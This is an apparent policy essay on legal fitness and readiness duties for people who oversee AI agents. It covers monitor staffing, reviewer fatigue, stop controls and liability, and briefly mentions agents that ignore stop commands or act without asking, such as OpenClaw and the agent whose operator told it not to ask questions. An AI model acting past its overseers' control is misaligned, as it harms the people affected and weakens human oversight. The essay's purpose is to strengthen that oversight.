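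Suppose instead that the agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor while she is ignoring her phone. The supplier could sue her employer, and in California the employer could not argue in its defense that the agent had acted by itself. Her drinking would matter only if a sober bookkeeper would have stopped the email, and an agent can send one faster than a person can unlock a phone. By contrast, a British pilot who drank the same wine while on stand-by would be committing a crime.

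## Whether agent operators should have to be fit and ready

Academics and legislators have proposed many rules for AI agents, but hardly any would require operators to be fit to intervene, for example by requiring a bookkeeper to stay sober while her agent pays invoices. Most would make someone liable for the harm an agent does, or make that person easier to identify. A legislature that wanted to impose a fitness duty would have to borrow more from the rules for pilots and remote drivers than from anything written about AI agents.

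### What the proposals would require

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, come closest to a fitness duty. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that she can make a real difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation and what she could do about it
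- self-control, meaning that she can choose a course of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks

Summer Yue may have had causal power over OpenClaw, but she lacked epistemic access because she did not know which words would stop it. The drunk bookkeeper lacks self-control, which an overseer can lose through drink, drugs, a seizure or severe lack of sleep. Sterz and colleagues add that a job can be so dull that no normal person could concentrate on it.

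They hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for dealing with the risk. Taken literally, this would excuse an overseer who was too drunk to control herself. They warn against using their account as a legal definition, and this example is a good reason not to. Husak's approach avoids the problem by focusing on her earlier choice to drink.

Legal scholars have mostly asked who should pay when an agent causes harm. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that AI agents do not have intentions as people do, so laws that depend on intention might leave nobody liable. They would hold the people and organisations that use agents to objective standards such as reasonable care, including care in supervising the agents. Using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce anyone's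 duty. If the bookkeeper's employer would have to check a new clerk's payments, it would have to check the agent's as well.

Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), draws on the law about people who act on behalf of others. In the United States, someone who appoints a human agent can be liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. He would divide liability among them according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The bookkeeper might have stopped a large mistaken payment but could not repay it. Her employer could probably have done both, so it should bear most of the liability.

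Under either proposal, a court would consider the bookkeeper's drinking only after something had gone wrong. A 2023 OpenAI paper on governing agentic AI systems recommends, in a passage Kolt quotes, that "at least one human entity" be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. Under that principle too, the drinking would be considered only after something had gone wrong. The paper also warns that agents' written reasoning might grow too long for users to follow.

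These duties are little use if nobody can find the operator, as Scott Shambaugh discovered. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed that each agent carry a unique identifier linking its actions to its user, developer and deployer. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of tagging an agent's phone calls with the identity of the person controlling it. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill from US senator Mark Warner, would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity and to let users revoke its permission to act for them, according to Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers*.

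Some operators have good reasons to stay anonymous. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national system in China that hides the operator's identity from other businesses but lets an authorised public body obtain it through due process. That would be enough to identify an operator when enforcing a fitness duty, but the police would still need other evidence of whether he was sober when the agent acted.

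The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives published as a discussion draft in December 2026, covers oversight more fully than any other American bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it could let a federal body require companies that develop the most advanced models to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The body could conceivably specify how many overseers a company needs, or how long they may work. But these requirements would not cover a firm that only uses an agent to pay invoices, because it does not develop such models. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

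No one appears to have published a proposal to test or license people specifically for supervising AI agents. The nearest proposals concern AI users in general. *The AI Driver's Licence*, posted on an online forum, is mainly about malicious use and accidents caused by how organisations work. An essay in TIME suggests restricting dangerous AI systems to vetted and trained users, some of whom would have a number like the one on a driving licence. A licence of this kind would show what an operator knew when tested, but not whether she is awake while supervising an agent.

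### A model duty

A legislature could build a duty for agent operators out of the rules for vehicles and aircraft:

1. A person is in charge of an agent if she has agreed to oversee it and can stop it. If nobody has agreed, whoever set it running is in charge.
2. The duty applies only while the agent, acting alone or with her approval, could endanger life or cause other people serious loss that nobody could reverse.
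3. The person in charge must be sober, rested and practised in using the agent's controls.
4. She must be able to answer a call from the agent in time to prevent the harm.
5. She has a defence if a fit person had taken over from her, or if the agent was not likely to need anybody while she was unfit.

The requirement that a person agree to be in charge comes from the British rule for pilots on stand-by. It excludes an IT administrator who could shut down the computer but never agreed to watch the agent. The fallback rule ensures that somebody is always in charge, as section 34B does for vehicles. A company that sets the agent running must appoint someone. Once that person has agreed, they should stay in charge until another fit person accepts the job, because a handover message that nobody reads does not transfer it.

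Shruti Rajagopalan gives a historical reason to insist on a named human. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she observes that the law has long dealt with corporations, Hindu idols and even rivers through human officeholders, whom it can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". The law has no such person to deal with when an agent runs with nobody in charge.

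The second clause defines which agents are dangerous enough for the requirement to apply. In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell would exempt an agent that fills in forms or helps to debug code, but suggests treating agents that spend money or sign contracts differently. That distinction is too simple, because it would group an agent that can buy £20 of printer paper with one that can empty a pension fund. It would be better to judge an agent by the worst harm its permissions allow. Permissions are also easier to check than abilities, since the employer can list the accounts the agent can use.

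A limit on each payment is not enough by itself, because an agent that may pay up to £500 without approval can still lose £100,000 by making 200 payments. The employer would also need to limit the total, and could then keep many agents below the threshold.

Fitness for desk work differs from fitness for driving. An overseer does not need a driving licence, and she may not need good eyesight if software can read the screen aloud. The alcohol experiments with drivers measured how people responded and controlled a car, not whether they could spot a forged invoice, so a drink-drive limit for overseers would rest on evidence about a different task. It would still be a reasonable starting point, because police and employers already know how to test for it and few people need to drink while supervising something dangerous.

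To count as practised, an operator should have stopped this particular agent in a drill. A drill takes a few minutes and shows whether the controls work from wherever she will be. If Yue had tried to stop OpenClaw from her phone while it was working on her test inbox, she might have learned which words would stop it.

The time allowed for an answer should depend on the harm:

longest acceptable delay = time until the harm is irreversible − time to understand the problem − time for the control to work

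Suppose a bank holds large payments for 30 minutes. The bookkeeper needs five minutes to check a doubtful invoice and one minute to cancel the payment, so she must answer within 24 minutes. She could have lunch nearby, but she couldn't go for a long swim. If the agent is about to email confidential prices to a competitor, there is no such delay, because nobody can recall the email. A readiness duty is useless there, so the agent has to ask before it sends anything.

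The defence depends on whether the agent was likely to need the operator, as a suitable defence for automated cars would. Unlike Sheldrake, the operator should bear only an evidential burden, because the developer usually knows far more than she does about the agent's failures.

An operator accused of failing to stop a harm should also be able to show, like a manager under *Park*, that she was powerless to prevent it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Their feelings do not settle who was to blame, but the law should also see a weaker causal link between a harm and an overseer whose only button did nothing.

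### The duty at home and in a hospital

A man drinks two bottles of wine while an agent sorts his email and answers routine messages. He is in charge of the agent and unfit to supervise it, but the duty does not apply because the agent can do little serious harm to anyone else. It might delete his holiday photographs, which would be his own loss, or send his aunt a rude reply, for which he could apologise.

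Now suppose that he is a solicitor and the inbox contains his clients' papers. The duty would then apply, because the agent might send a confidential document to the other side in a lawsuit, which could do a client serious and permanent harm. The simplest way to comply would be to make the agent hold every message with an attachment until Monday, whatever he tells it in the meantime. He could then drink as much as he liked without breaching the duty, and a good duty gives people this kind of reason to restrict the agent instead of themselves.

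A hospital agent that rearranges operations is more dangerous, because a patient may die if it postpones an urgent one. The hospital would have to put somebody in charge of the agent on every shift, probably a duty manager who knows which patients can wait. The agent might move routine appointments by itself but need the manager's approval to postpone anything urgent.

Suppose a surgeon calls in sick at five in the morning, three hours before an urgent operation. The hospital needs two hours to find a replacement, and the manager needs ten minutes to read the case, so she has to answer the agent within 50 minutes. Leaving the operating list unchanged would not help the patient, because the surgeon is not coming, so the agent should call a second person well before the 50 minutes are up.

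If the manager sleeps through the call because she has been drinking, she has breached the duty. If she sleeps through it because the hospital gave her two shifts in a row, the hospital deserves most of the blame. If she is sober and answers promptly but chooses the wrong patient to postpone, she has not breached the duty, though a court could still ask whether she was negligent.

### A company with 40 agents

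A company uses 40 agents to maintain software for hospitals and power stations. Before an agent changes a live system, it asks a person to check the change. Each agent sends three requests an hour, and each request takes two minutes to check:

40 agents × 3 requests × 2 minutes = 240 minutes of checking an hour

One person can work for 60 minutes in an hour, so the company needs at least four people working without breaks. Even four would be too few, because requests arrive unevenly. The figures below come from a standard queueing model, which assumes that requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to check.

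| People checking at any time | Share of their time spent checking | Requests per person per hour | Average wait before checking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 30 | Grows without limit |
| 5 | 80% | 24 | About 66 seconds |
| 6 | 67% | 20 | About 17 seconds |

If each person takes ten minutes off every hour, the company needs six people on shift to keep five working.

A company that wanted to save money might put one person in charge of all 40 agents. She would receive 120 requests an hour and have 30 seconds for each. She could be sober and still approve changes she had not understood. Requiring only that she be fit would not prevent this, so the company needs its own duty to employ enough people.

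The company also has to vary reviewers' work. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rarely refused a dangerous command once they had seen 50 prompts in a session. At 24 requests an hour, a reviewer would pass that number in just over two hours. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses the importance of giving overseers a stimulating task. The company could start by moving reviewers to other work every two hours, though nobody has shown that this would restore their attention.

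Software could clear the easy requests before a person saw them. If it cleared three-quarters, 30 requests an hour would remain. These would probably be harder, and if each took five minutes, checking them would still take 150 minutes of staff time every hour. A faulty update might also double the number of requests, in which case the company should pause some agents, much as Zoox can reduce its available vehicles when its remote staff are too busy.

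### Objections

If a duty covers only people who can stop an agent, they may give up the means of stopping it to avoid the duty. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that if liability depends on control, operators could avoid it "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". MJ Rathbun's operator did something similar by telling the agent not to ask questions.

The model duty reduces this incentive by making the person or company that starts an agent responsible for having somebody in charge. Removing the button would then breach the duty rather than avoid liability. Developers also need an incentive to provide a stop control. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model product liability bill that lists human control mechanisms among the factors for deciding whether an AI model is defective. A developer who sold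 an agent without a working stop control would therefore be easier to sue.

Some employees may still refuse to oversee an agent because they do not want the risk. This is much less worrying, since the employer would have to offer them better conditions, restrict the agent or stop using it.

A more basic objection is that sober operators may not help either. Kolt argues that human oversight is inadequate on its own, partly because agents can act faster than people can follow. He quotes three legal scholars on the difficulty of having humans monitor systems "designed to improve on human performance". Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, which is strong evidence for this view.

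The objection succeeds against any rule that treats a sober overseer as a sufficient safeguard. It is weaker against a fitness duty that applies only where a fit person has a realistic chance of preventing the harm. The hospital manager with 50 minutes has that chance, but a person watching an agent make 20 payments a second does not. When payments are that fast, the employer should limit them or use another program to check them. Kolt thinks agents that monitor other agents are promising, but points out that they can fail in the same ways.

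Several people may hold the same power over one agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises an argument by the legal scholar Anat Lior that an agent may have more than one principal, such as its developer and its deployer, and that they may be jointly liable. Joint liability helps to compensate the victim, who can recover the money from whoever has it, but it does much less to ensure that someone is ready to intervene. If five engineers share a night shift, each may go to sleep assuming that another is awake. The company should therefore name one person to be on duty at a time and record every handover, while the others remain free to step in.

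Criminal penalties would be excessive for most of this work, including the bookkeeper's. A regulator could instead fine companies that fail to put a fit person in charge, and leave individuals to workplace discipline unless the agent could endanger life. Even then, an unfit overseer should be guilty of a crime only if she knew she was on duty. An overseer who fears prosecution may also stop the agent at the slightest doubt, and unnecessary stops in a hospital can hurt patients.

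Finally, sobriety is easier to measure than competence, so regulators may enforce sobriety and neglect competence. A breath test takes a minute and produces a number, but an overseer who approves everything is no safer for being sober. One reader of *The AI Driver's Licence* predicted that a licence for AI users would test whether people followed arbitrary rules rather than whether they had expertise. A written examination carries that risk.

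Fake dangerous requests, like those Anthropic gave its testers, can measure how competent reviewers are on the job. A reviewer who checks 20 requests an hour for seven hours a day sees about 2,800 in 20 working days. If one in a hundred is fake, she sees 28. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the fakes will miss about three, while one who catches half will miss 14. That difference is large enough to show who needs more training or a different job. The results would also show whether everyone's performance fell late in a shift.

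### What could replace the duty

The case for punishing unfit operators is weaker if another rule would prevent the same harm at less cost.

Under strict liability, a company would pay for the harm its agent caused even if it had taken every care, so it would have its own reasons to keep its overseers sober. If breath tests cost £5,000 a year and saved £8,000 in expected claims, the company would buy them even if no law required sobriety. Courts would not have to decide whether the overseer should have intervened, so strict liability could largely replace a duty to intervene where the only question is compensation.

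Liability works badly if the firm cannot pay. Suppose a firm with £100,000 in assets runs an agent that has a one in a hundred chance of causing a £10 million loss. The expected loss is £100,000, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is £1,000. It has little reason to spend £5,000 on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer could charge more if nobody tested the overseers or ran drills. But compensation cannot undo a patient's death, so a hospital would still need fitness and readiness duties.

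Other proposals would make the developer pay. Another model bill, from the Future of Life Institute (2026), would impose strict liability on developers of frontier models for catastrophic harm, without requiring victims to prove that human control was absent. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would apply product liability to AI systems. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a deployer might have to take the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

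Developers, unlike users, can fix a stop command that recognises only certain words, so developer liability could replace an intervention duty where the controls failed or the agent gave no warning. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer should not escape liability just because the exact way the harm came about was new or obscure. But the developer does not choose who is on duty at a customer's office, and cannot easily tell whether that person has been drinking. If the developer always paid, the customer would also have less reason to make sure that whoever is on duty is fit to intervene.

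A licence for companies that run dangerous agents could cover staffing, shifts, drills and response times. British regulators may require the same of licensed vehicle operators. The licence could replace most of an individual's duty to be ready, since the company decides how many people are on call. The MONITOR Act, another American bill, would require approval for advanced models before release, which is different from licensing the companies that use them.

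The main drawback of licensing is its cost to small firms. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objects that licences for large AI developers would enrich the companies already in the market. Licences for operators could do the same if every shop that used an email agent needed one. Requiring licences only for operators of highly dangerous agents would avoid most of that problem.

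A regulator could also license the AI system itself. In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, the researcher Bergman describes a proposal for primary care in which an AI system would pass the examinations that doctors take, work under supervision, and then receive a time-limited licence for certain tasks. It might be allowed to recommend treatment but not to prescribe without a clinician. The system would need help less often, but the clinician who signed the prescriptions would still have to be sober.

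The simplest alternative is an agent that stops safely when nobody answers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a sandbox that freezes an agent if its supervisor disconnects. An agent could also ask the overseer every half-hour to confirm that she is there, and pause if she does not reply. For most office work this could replace the readiness duty entirely, because a task such as answering an invoice can wait until the afternoon.

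| Alternative | Duty it could replace | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with insurance | Intervention duty, for compensation | Deaths, and losses larger than the policy |
| Developer liability | Intervention duty, where controls or warnings fail | Careless staffing by the customer |
| Company licensing | Most of the individual's readiness duty | Firms below the threshold, and an overseer who drinks anyway |
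| Stopping safely when nobody answers | Readiness duty, where waiting is harmless | Work that cannot wait, and bad answers |

An agent that stops safely when its overseer doesn't respond protects against an overseer who has passed out, but not one who is drunk and still answering her phone. If the hospital manager approves the wrong postponement within ten seconds, the agent has no reason to pause. An engineer could add a second approver or a short alertness test, but a tired colleague may approve the same mistake and a drunk person may pass an easy test. The fitness duty is therefore the hardest to replace, at least for the few jobs in which one person's approval can kill somebody.
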